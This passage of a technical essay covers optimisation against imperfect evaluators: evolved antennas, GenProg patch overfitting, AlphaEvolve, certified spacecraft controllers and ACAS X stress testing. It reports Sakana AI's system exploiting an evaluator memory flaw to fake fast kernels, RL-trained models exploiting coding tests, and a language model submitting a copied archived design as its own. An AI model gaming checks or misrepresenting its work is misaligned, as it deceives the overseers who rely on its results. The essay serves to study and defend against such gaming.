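The antenna team searched with a simulator and used measurement as a separate check, so the search could exploit the simulator's errors but not the test chamber's. If the best design had relied on a simulator error, its measured gain would probably have differed from the prediction. Linden, who worked for the company that helped design the antenna, said evolved antennas nearly always perform as simulated when first built. This is a supplier's claim about its own product, but it fits the results for ST5.

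### GenProg and its reported repairs

GenProg starts with a buggy program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails because of the bug. It makes candidate patches by deleting statements and by inserting or swapping in statements from elsewhere in the program. The fitness of a patch depends on how many tests the patched program passes, and the search stops when a patched program passes all of them. In 2012, GenProg's developers reported that it repaired 55 of 105 bugs in large, widely used programs, including the PHP and Python interpreters and the image library libtiff.

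Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, downloaded the patches, applied them and looked at what the patched programs did. They called a patch plausible if it gave the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it removed the bug. They also examined RSRepair, which replaces GenProg's evolutionary search with random search, and AE, which tries to avoid testing equivalent patches more than once. For comparison, they wrote a deliberately crude system called Kali, which can only remove functionality, by deleting code, forcing a branch to go one way, or making a function return early.

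| System | Bugs reported as repaired | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | (written for the comparison) | 27 | 3 |

Of the 414 patches GenProg had produced for its 55 bugs, only 110 were plausible and 5 were correct. Of the plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to a single change that deleted code or made the program stop or return early. Kali therefore did at least as well as the evolutionary search.

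Qi and colleagues judged that 36 of the 105 cases were deliberate changes to a program's functions, not bugs, so these could not have been repaired in the ordinary sense. Whether a patch is correct can also be a matter of opinion, but they argue that it was clear for the patches they examined, and their verdicts agreed with the developers' own patches. For each plausible patch they judged incorrect, they also wrote a test that it fails.

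### Two ways to pass a test suite

The 304 implausible patches passed because the software that ran the tests did not properly check the results. For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished with exit code 0, which usually means it reported no error, and did not compare the output image with the correct one. As a result, 137 patches that produced wrong output passed.

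The script that tested PHP patches was itself written in PHP, and GenProg's software ran it with the patched copy of PHP, so a patch could change how the script behaved. GenProg's software then checked only the upper eight bits of the script's result code, which could be zero if the script crashed with a memory error. A patch that broke PHP badly enough to crash the script could therefore pass. This fault accounts for the other 167 implausible patches.

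The remaining wrong patches gave the right output on every test, but the tests covered too little. Often, the test that exposed a bug was the only one that used the faulty feature, so removing the feature made that test pass without affecting the others. One libtiff bug was a faulty check for integer overflow, a calculation whose result is too large for the space reserved for it. The tests included a case where the check wrongly reported an overflow, but none where an overflow occurred. The generated patches deleted the check, which reopened a known security hole that lets an attacker run code on the machine. A patch for the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files.

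Researchers call this second fault overfitting to the test suite. A human programmer with the same tests would seldom delete the feature, because the programmer knows what it is for and wants it to work. Qi and colleagues conclude that a test suite can be good enough for human developers but too weak for an automatic search.

An earlier study of how easy GenProg's patches are to maintain did not expose the problem. Programmers in the study did as well on maintenance questions about code patched by GenProg as on questions about code patched by humans, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues point out that a change that only deletes code is naturally easy to maintain, and that the study does not indicate whether any of the programmers thought the patches were wrong.

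Held-out tests can reveal overfitting. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) tested repair systems, including GenProg, on small programs written by students. Each program had two separate test suites. The repair systems used one suite to produce patches, and the researchers then ran the patched programs on the other. Patches that passed every test in the first suite often failed some in the second. This check works only as long as nobody uses the second suite to choose between patches.

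### Code evolved with language models

Later systems replaced random edits with edits proposed by a language model. The best known is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 and Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. The system gives a language model some earlier programs with their scores and prompts it for an improvement. It runs the new program, scores it and stores it for possible use in later rounds. To save computing time, it can try each program on easy cases first and move on to harder ones only if the results are promising.

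A language model can write patches that make sense, which GenProg seldom did by shuffling statements. But the system still keeps whatever the evaluation function scores highly, so the basic weakness remains. Google therefore added further checks before using the results, which varied by product.

One of AlphaEvolve's products was a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. When a machine runs out of memory, its free processors go to waste, and the rule was meant to reduce this waste. AlphaEvolve scored candidate rules in a simulator that replayed past workloads. The engineers then tested the best rule on more recent workloads that the search had not used, introduced it across the data centres, and measured the effect. They report that it recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average, in line with the simulator's prediction. They preferred the rule to a policy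 from deep reinforcement learning partly because it was a short piece of readable code.

AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips. A mistake in a chip is very expensive to correct after manufacture, so the circuit had to pass the standard checks that a modified circuit still computes the same function. The chip designers also confirmed the change. AlphaEvolve also sped up code for attention, a central operation in language models. During the search, the system compared each version with the original code on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

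Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, had fewer safeguards when it announced its AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025. The system used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs). The company reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. Outside programmers soon ran the kernels. Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, found that one with a reported speed-up of 150 times was about three times slower than the standard version.

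Sakana AI acknowledged the error within days. It said the system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which in some cases let kernels avoid the check for correct results. Such a flaw can arise when the evaluator runs the standard version and then gives the new kernel a block of memory that still contains the right answer. A kernel that does nothing then appears correct and extremely fast. The company also found that the system had exploited other weaknesses in the benchmark tasks.

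The same group later published a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange and colleagues, 2025). It tests kernels under more varied conditions, which removes some easy ways to cheat. For example, if every correct output is within 0.01 of zero and the check tolerates errors of 0.01, a kernel that always returns zero will pass, but it will fail on inputs that produce larger outputs. The group also had language models inspect kernels for errors before the kernels were run. Language models trained by reinforcement learning exploit coding tests in similar ways.

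### Would better tests have been enough?

Much of the evidence supports the view that GenProg's tests were poor and that better ones would have solved the problem. Checking libtiff's output properly and running PHP's tests with an unmodified copy of PHP would have eliminated nearly three quarters of the patches. Kernels are even easier to check than most software, because the standard version gives the right answer for any input, up to rounding. This gives testers a test oracle, which they lack for a new design such as the antenna.

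More test cases would not have corrected either the PHP fault or the CUDA Engineer's memory flaw. If a crash counts as a pass, or if the right answer is already in memory, the candidate will pass the added tests too. The remedy is to separate the evaluator from the candidate, so that the candidate can't alter the checking program or read the expected answers.

Qi and colleagues tested the reply. They repaired the software that ran the tests, added tests that exposed the known bad patches, and reran GenProg for every bug and random starting point that had led to an incorrect patch. GenProg produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all plausible but wrong. When they added one more test for each of these two bugs and ran GenProg again, it produced no patches.

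The better tests were useful, since having no patch is safer than having one that opens a security hole. But they did not enable GenProg to repair the bugs, and Qi and colleagues give two possible reasons. First, GenProg may not have been able to generate the right patches. The search space of a later system, SPR, contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and only 3 of those patches were in GenProg's search space. Second, the fitness function may have given the search little guidance. Most of the bugs made only one test fail, so an unpatched program and a fully repaired one differed by a single point, with no intermediate score for a partial repair. RSRepair's developers reported that random search found patches faster than GenProg did.

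The likelihood that a patch that passes the tests is correct also depends on the range of possible patches. Kali typically considered between 900 and 1,700 patches for each bug. Suppose that one patch in 1,500 is correct and that each wrong patch has a 1% chance of passing. About 15 wrong patches will pass along with the correct one, so a passing patch chosen at random has about a 1 in 16 chance of being correct. If stricter tests pass only 0.1% of wrong patches, 1.5 wrong patches pass on average, and the chance of choosing the correct one rises to about 40%. If the range contains no correct patch, every patch that passes is wrong, however strict the tests are.

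Other repair systems improved these odds by using information beyond the tests. Prophet learned the features that successful patches tend to have from a large collection of human patches, and tried the most promising candidates first. It produced correct patches for 14 of the 105 bugs, compared with GenProg's 2. CodePhage took code from other programs that correctly handled the input that caused the error, and repaired 10 bugs in seven programs. ClearView learned which conditions always held while a program ran normally, and enforced them when an attack broke them. It stopped 9 of the 10 security attacks in its evaluation, although Qi and colleagues could confirm only that at least 4 of its patches were correct.

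The antenna was easier to test thoroughly than software because its gain changes gradually with direction. It transmitted at a wavelength of about 3.5 cm and was at most about 15 cm across. An antenna of this size produces beams roughly 13° wide or more at that wavelength, so its gain changes gradually between measurements 5° apart. The satellite's body can add finer ripples, which is one reason to measure the antenna on a mock-up. Software behavior doesn't vary smoothly across inputs, so a program can handle a million inputs correctly and fail on the next one because it is the first to need a deleted line of code.

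The antenna's specification was also short and nearly complete. Gain, reflected power, weight and size covered most of what the mission needed, and the flight-qualification tests covered much of the rest. GenProg's test suites had to represent everything users expect of PHP or gzip, most of which nobody had written down. A GPU kernel falls between the two, because its intended output is known exactly but it has far too many possible inputs to test them all. Only a check of the code itself, by an expert or by mathematical proof, can cover the untested inputs.

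## Evolving controllers together with proofs of their safety

The antenna team could build its designs and measure them on the ground, but a spacecraft that has to change its control strategy during a mission has no test chamber, and instructions from Earth may arrive too late. Greenwood and Song (2002), in *How to Evolve Safe Control Strategies*, proposed that the spacecraft evolve new strategies and try out on itself only those that a mathematical check had shown to be safe. The paper is a two-page proposal without experiments.

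In the proposal, each strategy is a finite state machine, with a fixed list of internal states and rules for moving between them. A program called a model checker starts with the set of states that break a safety rule. It adds every state that can reach this set in one step, and repeats this until the set stops growing. If the final set contains no starting state, the strategy can never break the rule. For example, suppose state 5 breaks the rule, state 4 can lead to state 5, and state 2 can lead to state 4. The set grows from {5} to {4, 5} to {2, 4, 5}. A machine that starts in state 1 is safe if states 1 and 3 lead only to each other.

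Greenwood and Song would discard unsafe strategies at once and judge the rest by how well they work on the real spacecraft. They consider the safety check guaranteed because the state machine describes the strategy completely. But the state machine does not describe the spacecraft, so, as with the gearbox, checking the controller alone can rule out a forbidden command but not an overheated engine.

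Katz and Peled (2014), in *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking*, later used the same combination to write and correct programs. They note that the search does not always find a program with all the required properties.

### Lyapunov certificates

A spacecraft's position and velocity can take infinitely many values, so a checker cannot go through them one by one. Control engineers instead use a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number V to each state. V must be zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) notes that engineers usually construct these functions by hand and model them on energy. A pendulum with friction, for instance, loses energy until it hangs still.

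Suppose a cart stands x metres from its target, and a controller moves it by u = −x/2 every second. Its next position is x − x/2 = x/2. The function V(x) = x² is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and its next value is (x/2)² = V(x)/4. V falls by three quarters every second, which proves that the cart approaches its target from any starting point. If the cart starts within 1 metre, it is within 2 cm after n = 6 seconds, the first whole number for which 1/4ⁿ ≤ 0.02². With the controller u = −2.5x, the next position is −1.5x and V grows by a factor of 2.25, so the proof fails.

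A thruster changes a spacecraft's velocity, not its position directly. For motion along a line in steps of one second, a simple model is

x⁺ = x + v, v⁺ = v + u,

where x is the position, v is the velocity, u is the thrust per unit of mass and ⁺ marks the next value. The controller u = −x/4 − v brings the spacecraft to rest at the target, but V = x² + v² does not prove it. From x = 1 and v = 1, the next state is x = 2 and v = −1/4, so V rises from 2 to about 4.06.

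The function V = 5x² + 8xv + 16v² does work. It equals 5(x + 4v/5)² + (64/5)v², a sum of squares with positive coefficients, so it is positive everywhere except at the target. Substituting the next state gives V⁺ = V − x² − 11v², so V falls at every step. Anyone can confirm these two identities with exact fractions, without knowing how V was found. A function with such evidence is called a Lyapunov certificate.

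The choice of V also affects how strong a guarantee the engineer can give. If the spacecraft starts at rest 1 metre away, its position and velocity together come within 0.02 of the target after 10 seconds. The fastest rate of decrease that holds everywhere for this V is about 18.6% per second, which guarantees that the spacecraft gets this close only after 40 seconds. A better V can lower the guaranteed time without any change to the controller.

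*Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming* (Verdier and Mazo, 2020) evolved formulas for a controller and a Lyapunov-like function together. Half of a candidate's fitness came from testing the required conditions at sample points, and half from a solver that tried to prove them everywhere. Fitness reached its maximum of 1 only when the solver had proved all of them. When a proof failed, the solver supplied points where a condition was violated or nearly violated, and the algorithm added these to its sample. For a pendulum on a cart, the method took about three minutes on average and produced a short formula, whereas a grid-based tool needed a controller with 26,340 pieces. On two of the five test systems, the method found no controller that worked with periodic sensor readings.

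### Proof-carrying evolution

*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to spacecraft, with language models proposing some of the candidates. The name refers to proof-carrying code, George Necula's 1997 scheme in which a program's supplier includes a proof that the program obeys a safety policy, and the user checks the proof before running it. The loop resembles AlphaEvolve's, but the language models choose numbers for a fixed type of controller instead of writing code. The spacecraft carries only the finished control law.

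For the two simpler problems, each candidate consists of a table of gains, K, and a table L. K sets the thrust as a weighted sum of the positions and velocities. L defines a quadratic V like the one above and ensures that it is positive. Each run starts with 28 candidates and lasts 24 generations. Every third generation, a language model receives the best candidates with their scores and proposes eight new ones. Random mutation produces all other proposals, so the model contributes about one in eight overall.

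After a quick numerical screen, the checker tests each certificate condition using exact fractions. It rewrites the expression as a weighted sum of squares, as in the example, and rejects the candidate if any weight is zero or negative. This takes milliseconds. Certified candidates rank ahead of uncertified ones, and a run can return only a certified design.

For the best run of each method, a program then writes a proof in Lean by inserting the exact numbers into a template. Lean checks it without help from a language model or an outside solver. A second proof confirms that the numbers in the certificate match the stated equations of motion and gains.

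Unlike the convergence proofs for Q-learning, these proofs are about the controller rather than the optimiser that produced it. As with the frozen gearbox table, users need to trust only the proof checker and the statement proved, not the mutation code or the language model.

The checker has to be exact. Five earlier methods had produced certificates for 19 systems under their own, sometimes looser, conditions. When Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) rechecked these certificates under strict conditions in *LLM2Cert*, only 11 passed. Jain and colleagues found that rounding logarithms could make a guarantee one step too short. With V multiplied by 0.99996 at each step, the rounded calculation gave 10,000 steps where the exact answer was 10,001. They found a more serious fault in the program that audited their Lean proofs. It relied on a printed report that the proof file could forge, so it accepted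 a proof of a false statement. Its replacement gets the list of assumptions each proof uses directly from Lean.

### Three spacecraft problems

In the docking problem, a spacecraft starts a little over a metre from its target, and its speed in metres per second must not exceed 0.2 plus half its distance from the target in metres. The checker searches for a level c such that the region where V ≤ c contains every planned starting point and no state that breaks the speed limit. Because V never rises, a spacecraft that starts in this region cannot leave it. The objective is the number of one-second steps within which the certificate guarantees arrival.

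In the pursuit problem, the target also moves, with a thrust of up to 0.01 metres per second squared. The cart example shows how a certificate can cover every possible evasion. Suppose each step also adds a push w of at most 0.01 metres, so that the cart's next position is x/2 + w. Since (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², the next V is at most V/2 + 0.0002. Applying this repeatedly brings the bound on V towards 0.0002/(1 − 1/2) = 0.0004, a distance of 2 cm, whatever the sequence of pushes. The objective in the pursuit problem is the corresponding radius around the target. The theorem covers all evasive manoeuvres within the thrust limit, whereas a simulation can try only some of them. For one design with a certified radius of 0.0286, the largest distance reached in an attack over about 5,000 simulated steps was 0.0133.

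The third problem is to turn a spacecraft to a given orientation. No continuous controller can do this from every starting orientation, so the certificate covers only a region. The objective is the largest pointing error that the region is guaranteed to contain when the spacecraft starts at rest. Each candidate is a set of fifteen gains that define both the controller and the certificate, and the condition that V decreases is a fourth-degree inequality in twelve variables.

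During this search, the checker used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so a rounding error could have led it to accept a false certificate. Jain and colleagues rechecked the winner of each run in exact arithmetic, and all 158 passed with their angles unchanged. A separate exact check confirmed that V was positive for all 158, which the search had not tested. The Lean proofs for this problem show that V decreases over one step within the region but, unlike the docking and pursuit proofs, do not include a theorem about whole trajectories.

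### Language models and classical search

Jain and colleagues ran each method about twenty times on each problem. The table gives the median results.

| Method | Docking: guaranteed steps (lower is better) | Pursuit: guaranteed radius (lower is better) | Orientation: guaranteed angle (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.5 | 0.02857 | 105.2° |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38 | 0.02960 | 98.5° |
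| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.5 | 0.02986 | 102.0° |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95 | 0.04009 | 99.9° |
| Random mutation alone | 152 | 0.04140 | 98.7° |
| Best standard classical method | 52 | 0.03388 | 105.2° |
| Classical method that also optimises the certificate | 40 | 0.02862 | – |

The language models Astra and Sol beat the best standard method in every docking and pursuit run. However, the standard methods chose their certificates by textbook rules, while the models chose the controller and certificate together. When the researchers added a classical optimiser that also adjusts the certificate to suit the objective, most of the models' lead disappeared. In one pursuit design, replacing the evolved certificate with a textbook one, without changing the controller, worsened the guaranteed radius from 0.0286 to 0.0452.

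In every pursuit run, Astra proposed its final design in its first batch. The experiments cannot show whether Astra worked out the design or recalled something similar from training.

On the orientation problem, the best standard method was CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that adapts the size and direction of its mutations. No language model detectably beat it when the model wrote about one in five proposals. Writing every proposal raised Opus's median to 115.7°, which beat CMA-ES, but lowered Sol's to 93.7°. A hand-tuned controller reached 126.9°, higher than every median, although one Opus run reached 128.2°. The searches started from deliberately weak designs, so these figures show how well each method improved a poor design within 120 proposals, not how good a design it could eventually find.

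### Checking during the search or afterwards

A simpler approach is to search for a controller that performs well in simulation and look for a certificate at the end. Jain and colleagues tested this on the docking problem, using random mutation without a language model. They compared two sets of twenty runs with the same starting candidates, mutation method and objective, which was the cost in simulation. In one set, the algorithm reserved half the places among the selected parents for certified candidates, while in the other it selected parents on cost alone.

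With the reserved places, 515 of the 10,120 new proposals had valid certificates, but no new proposals did when the places were removed. The starting populations in the second set contained 144 certified designs, but all were gone after the first generation.

A proposal can fail because its certificate is poor even though its controller is sound. The researchers therefore tried to construct new certificates for the 9,399 controllers from the second set that passed a quick stability test. A standard method, tried with eight different settings, certified none of them, and a more powerful one, tried with twenty, certified two. The same methods did certify controllers from the starting populations, so the methods were not simply too weak for the problem.

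The likely explanation is that selection on cost alone led the search away from controllers that are easy to certify, and later mutations never brought it back. When places were reserved for certified designs, many new candidates were small changes to a controller that already had a proof. The choice of objective still mattered. With the reserved places, selection on simulated cost gave a median guarantee of 344 steps, compared with 152 when the search optimised the guarantee itself.

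### Why a missing certificate does not prove danger

The other 9,397 controllers may still be safe. A valid certificate proves that a controller has the stated property, but a failed search shows only that the methods used did not find a certificate of the kind they searched for. In the example of motion along a line, x² + v² fails as a certificate even though the controller works.

Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018) note in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* that a stable linear system always has a quadratic Lyapunov function. Docking is harder because the same function must also prove that the spacecraft obeys the speed limit. Jain and colleagues describe aggressive controllers that were provably stable and broke no limit in simulation, but for which no region of the required shape both contained the starting points and stayed within the speed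 limit. Actual trajectories may use only a small part of such a region, so the spacecraft may never reach the states in it that break the limit.

For nonlinear systems, there may be no certificate of the chosen kind at all. Ahmadi and El Khadir give the example

dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y,

in which every trajectory approaches zero. The function log(1 + x²) + y² proves this, but no polynomial can. When y is large, x grows enormously before it shrinks. From x = 1 and y = 10, it reaches about 810 by the time y has fallen to 1, and from x = 1 and y = 20 it reaches about 9 million. V would have to be lower at these distant points than at the start. A logarithm grows slowly enough for that, but a polynomial does not.

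This system does have a quadratic certificate close to zero. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (Liu and Fitzsimmons, 2026) constructs a stable system with whole-number coefficients that has no polynomial certificate even close to zero. The paper gives a non-polynomial certificate for it, and the main result was checked in Lean. A search limited to polynomials could run forever on this second system without certifying it.

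A safety engineer may still be right to reject a controller without a certificate, since a design must be shown to be safe. But the search may then discard better controllers than the one it returns.

### Limits of the guarantee

Proof-carrying evolution adjusts numbers in controllers and certificates whose form people have chosen. LLM2Cert searches more widely by having a language model write the formula for the certificate and, where needed, the controller. A solver or Lean then checks every condition. Cao and colleagues report that LLM2Cert succeeded on 81 of 105 test systems, compared with 63 when the model had only one attempt and no feedback.

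A larger problem is that each proof concerns a mathematical model of the spacecraft. The docking and pursuit models update the position using only the velocity at the start of each second, as in the example above. A real thruster that fires throughout the second also moves the spacecraft by u/2 metres in that time, for a thrust of u metres per second squared. Jain and colleagues rechecked 24 designs with equations that include this movement. All 24 still had a valid certificate, but the guarantees changed.

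For docking, the guaranteed number of steps changed by a factor of 0.78 to 1.08. For pursuit, the six designs with the smallest radii got worse by factors of 2.9 to 4.7, and the other six by only 1.04 to 1.55. The leading designs, including those of Astra, Sol and Opus, lost their lead. In an exploratory simulation with the new equations, the first six kept the target within 0.029 to 0.043, while the other six stayed below 0.024. The search had favoured designs that were especially good under the simplified equations. The proofs were all correct, but the evaluator had still misidentified the best design.

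The pursuit model also does not limit the pursuer's thrust. Astra's designs reached 0.92 metres per second squared in simulation, over four times the 0.2 the researchers assumed for realistic thrusters. When they capped docking thrust at 0.2, they could still prove that V decreases for 11 of 12 designs, but this proof does not guarantee that the capped thrusters keep the craft within the speed limit. The docking and pursuit guarantees apply only at one-second intervals, not to the motion in between. An engineer therefore still has to validate the equations and the specification.

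The checker also cannot detect where a candidate came from. In a pilot run on the docking problem, a language model with read access to the project's files found an archived design from an earlier run and submitted it as its own, with all 24 numbers identical. The checker correctly accepted the design because its certificate was valid, but the run gave no evidence of how well the model could search. When the researchers hid the files and repeated the run, the resulting guarantee was 2.6 times worse.

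The researchers excluded the contaminated run and isolated the later ones more strictly. Each later run had its own home folder and could read only approved files. An empty working folder would not have been enough, because the model could still open files elsewhere by their full path and the software saved prompts and replies from earlier sessions. The evaluator ran as a separate service that the model could not alter. The researchers also compared submissions with earlier winners, although this detects only exact copies.

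## ACAS X: an optimised collision-avoidance system accepted as an aviation standard

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) advises pilots on how to avoid another aircraft in the last minute before a possible collision. An optimiser computed its policy, and in 2018 a standards body accepted ACAS X as the successor to a system of hand-written rules. No proof covers its whole task, because no manoeuvre can keep two aircraft apart if they are already too close, and no model fully predicts what a pilot will do. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its research partners therefore relied on large simulations, flight tests, automated searches for failures and proofs of limited scope.

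### From rules to a table

Large airliners carry an older system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a review by a group that includes developers of ACAS X, describes how TCAS works. It projects the paths of both aircraft forward in straight lines. If the aircraft will soon pass too close to each other, it calculates whether a climb or a descent would separate them more, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds. It then issues the weakest advisory in that direction that gives enough vertical separation, such as "descend at 1,500 feet per minute".

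By earlier estimates, TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both pilots comply. But it raises many unnecessary alerts in crowded airspace. Its many if-then rules also interact, so a small change can affect the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are hard to predict.

ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of numbers. For each situation, the table gives the expected cost of every available advisory, and the system issues the cheapest. The table comes from a Markov decision process. In the versions that give vertical advisories, the state consists of five quantities:

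- the intruder's altitude relative to the pilot's own aircraft
- the own aircraft's vertical speed
- the intruder's vertical speed
- the time until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation
- the advisory already in force

Summarising all horizontal motion as a single time keeps the table small enough to compute. The actions are the advisories, which include "do not climb", "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" and "clear of conflict" (no action needed). The transition model treats the intruder's vertical accelerations as random, with an average of zero. It also gives the pilot the same chance of starting to respond in each second, so the delay varies. A collision carries a very large penalty, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a small one.

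### One backward step

Dynamic programming fills in the table from the end of an encounter towards its beginning. In a small example, suppose altitudes come in levels and the aircraft collide if they are on the same level when time runs out. The penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 20 for an advisory. The intruder is one level above, and one time step remains.

Without an advisory, the gap has a 25% chance of closing by one level, a 50% chance of staying the same and a 25% chance of widening. If the system tells the pilot to descend, these chances become 5%, 25% and 70%. The expected costs are

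no advisory: 0.25 × 1,000 = 250

descend: 20 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 70.

The table stores both numbers, and the lower one, 70, becomes the cost of this state. If the intruder is two levels above with one step left, the gap cannot close in time, so the lowest cost is 0.

The calculation then moves back one step. With two steps left and the intruder two levels above, the costs are

no advisory: 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 0 = 17.5

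descend: 20 + 0.05 × 70 = 23.5.

Here waiting is better, because the aircraft will probably stay apart and the system can still issue an advisory at the next step. The full-sized policy also delays some alerts. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the intruder is at nearly the same altitude but still some way off, and the policy waits until it is clearer whether the intruder will pass above or below. The policy also issues no advisory when a collision is so close that neither a climb nor a descent could prevent it.

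This is the same update as in value iteration, but the remaining time in the example only decreases, so one backward pass gives the exact costs for the model. The computer takes the probabilities from the model, so it never has to try an action. Most reinforcement learning, including the gearbox's Q-learning, has no such model and learns by trial, so its results also depend on which situations it tried and how often. The costs in the ACAS X table can still be wrong if the model is wrong or the grid of states is too coarse.

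### Choosing an advisory from uncertain measurements

An aircraft's sensors measure the intruder's position and speed with some error. TCAS works from a single best estimate, whereas ACAS X uses a set of possible states, each with a probability. It looks up the penalty for each advisory in every possible state, interpolating between grid points, and averages the results, weighted by probability.

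In the example with one step left, suppose the intruder is one level above with probability p and otherwise two levels above. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 250p. Descending has an expected cost of 70p + 20(1 − p), or 20 + 50p. The system should therefore issue the advisory once p exceeds 10%, even though the intruder is then probably at the safer distance. This method, called QMDP, is an approximation because it plans as if the uncertainty would disappear after the present decision.

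ACAS X adjusts the costs again during flight to account for factors missing from the table. For example, it discourages descents near the ground. When both aircraft have a collision-avoidance system, one system chooses its advisory first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb". ACAS X then adds a large cost to any advisory that conflicts with the message.

### Tuning the costs

Designers must judge how heavily to penalise an unnecessary alert relative to a collision. Too low a penalty produces so many alerts that pilots may stop trusting them, while too high a penalty makes the system warn too late. Katz and colleagues report that the developers spent 15 months adjusting the logic, by hand and with automatic optimisation, and measuring the effects in simulation. The result had to satisfy the FAA, European air traffic authorities, manufacturers and pilots' associations.

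The simulations used encounter models, which are statistical models of how aircraft behave near each other. Researchers built them from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. One part of each model randomly selects the aircraft's starting positions and speeds, and another generates their movements from one moment to the next. Both parts preserve links between variables, such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster.

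The main safety measure is the probability of a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. According to Katz and colleagues, the chance that such an event is an actual collision is less than one in ten. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces results that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory presented for a late development version of ACAS Xa, the variant meant to replace TCAS.

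| Measure | Simulated encounters | TCAS | ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-collision probability, radar-based national model | 5,956,128 | 0.000218 | 0.000174 | 20% |
| Near-collision probability, second set | 75,173,906 | 0.000436 | 0.000363 | 17% |
| Near-collision probability, third set | 100,000 | 0.0411 | 0.0187 | 54% |
| Aircraft receiving alerts | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
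| Encounters with a reversed advisory | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

ACAS Xa was better on every measure, but the safety gain ranged from 17% to 54% depending on the set of encounters. The comparison is more reliable than the absolute probabilities, since both systems faced the same simulated traffic. However, the developers had tuned the costs using simulation results, so retesting on the same encounters would be subject to the optimiser's curse. Katz and colleagues note that other organisations often evaluate such systems independently and report to the standards committees.

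In two flight-test campaigns, crews flew 279 scripted encounters, with geometries that let them keep a safe distance throughout. Even 279 independent successes would show only that the failure rate is below about 1%, so these flights were too few to estimate the probabilities in the table. The developers used them to correct the simulation tools, collect pilots' opinions and find performance problems. In a later nine-month evaluation, ACAS Xa flew in ordinary operation across the United States. This evaluation showed that the traffic alerts, which precede advisories, and the software that tracks other aircraft needed changes.

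### Searching for likely failures

Random simulation gives a failure rate but finds few failures to study when they are rare. Lee and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to look for them. The learner controls the random events in the simulator, in this case how the pilots fly when they are not following an advisory. Its reward has three parts:

- at each step, the logarithm of the probability of the chosen event
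- at the end, a bonus if the aircraft had a near mid-air collision
- otherwise, a penalty equal to the smallest distance between them

The penalty guides the search towards close encounters. The logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence, which steers the search away from improbable failures. Without them, the search could make one pilot dive at the other aircraft at the last moment. The search algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, tries many sequences and concentrates on extending those that have scored well.

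In tests of an ACAS Xa prototype, 18 of 100 searches with two aircraft found a near mid-air collision, as did 25 of 100 with three. The researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble, and the search then looked for ways to cause it, so these figures are not failure rates. In a separate comparison with the same computing time, ordinary random simulation found no near mid-air collisions.

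In several of the two-aircraft failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the system had issued an advisory but before the pilot responded, and the pilot then began to climb towards the other aircraft from below. Other failures involved steep turns, sudden vertical manoeuvres or a pilot who first moved against the advisory. With three aircraft, the search found cases in which each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. All three followed the same vertical instruction and gained no separation. The ACAS X team already knew about this problem, which comes from coordinating aircraft in pairs, and was working on it.

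The researchers also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. They kept the ten best sequences from each of 2,700 starting positions. In 28 of these 27,000 sequences, from 10 starting positions, only ACAS X had a near collision. When they searched for encounters in which only TCAS failed, they found 39, from 22 starting positions. The later alerts that make ACAS X less disruptive sometimes left too little time when an aircraft was climbing or descending very fast, a weakness that a single average would not have shown.

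An automated search for failures can exploit flaws in the simulator, just as a search for designs can. Lee and colleagues' simulator left out the traffic alerts that warn pilots before an advisory, so it probably overstated the likelihood of sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft. In one failure, it was unclear whether the aircraft could have reached their starting positions. The simulated sensors had no noise and the pilots always eventually complied, so the search could not find failures caused by bad measurements or by a pilot who ignored the advisory. Katz and colleagues note that testers have since applied the method to driving systems and language models.

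### Proving where an advisory is safe

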